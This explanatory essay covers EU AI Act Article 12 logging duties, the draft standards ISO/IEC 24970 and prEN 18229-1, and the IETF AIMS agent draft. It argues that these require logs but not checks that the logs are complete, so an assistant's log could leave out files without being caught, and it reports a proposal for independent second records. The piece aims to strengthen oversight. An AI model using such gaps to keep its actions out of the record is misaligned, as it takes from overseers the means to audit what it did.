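The main legal requirement for AI logs in Europe is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. It requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German engineering association, lists the purposes of these logs as detecting risks and substantial changes to the system, letting providers monitor it after release, and helping organisations monitor its operation while they use it.

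These duties do not apply yet. An amending law adopted by the EU in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on the 27th of that month, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows, the logging rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. An assistant that summarises contracts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

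Article 12 requires systems to be capable of logging, but it doesn't require tests of whether the logs are complete. As Zhao points out, it also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A system whose log usually works but omits files when users ask for a table is arguably still capable of automatic recording.

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical specification, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU has officially cited a European standard, authorities presume that products that follow it comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Neither standard was final in June 2026, and according to Zhao, the international one was still at the final-draft stage in September.

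Under the draft international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), developers are to choose which events to log according to risk, and logging functions "shall" produce logs that accurately represent those events. The draft mentions checking that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering only in a list of things that logging "can" include. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "can" a possibility, so checking for completeness is optional. A clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies may come closer to a completeness check, but such monitoring is more likely to detect a logger that stops working than one that leaves a single file out of an otherwise normal record.

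The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which covers more than the absence of tampering. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. A missing log entry might qualify, although the software would have to know that an entry was due. These definitions make completeness a goal but don't explain how to test for it. VDE's overview of the two drafts, which goes through the international one clause by clause, mentions no comparison with an independent record.

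A developer could reasonably argue that the duty to produce accurate logs implies a duty to check them. But even this duty is limited, because providers choose which events to log based on risk. If a provider decides that reading a file is not a relevant event, a log without file names may satisfy the standard.

Some guidance written specifically for agents has a similar weakness. Zhao examined AIMS, a draft on agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. AIMS requires audit records to reveal tampering. Its minimum fields include the action the agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore apparently meet the minimum by recording that the assistant read a file, without naming the file.

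Zhao recommends that future guidance require a second writer for every important type of action, and a routine comparison of the two records. This would test whether the records are complete, a considerable improvement on the current drafts. But it would detect omissions only in requests that employees happen to make, and only after the harness had failed to log a real access. The guidance would also have to require tests with varied wordings to find such gaps before an employee's request triggers them.
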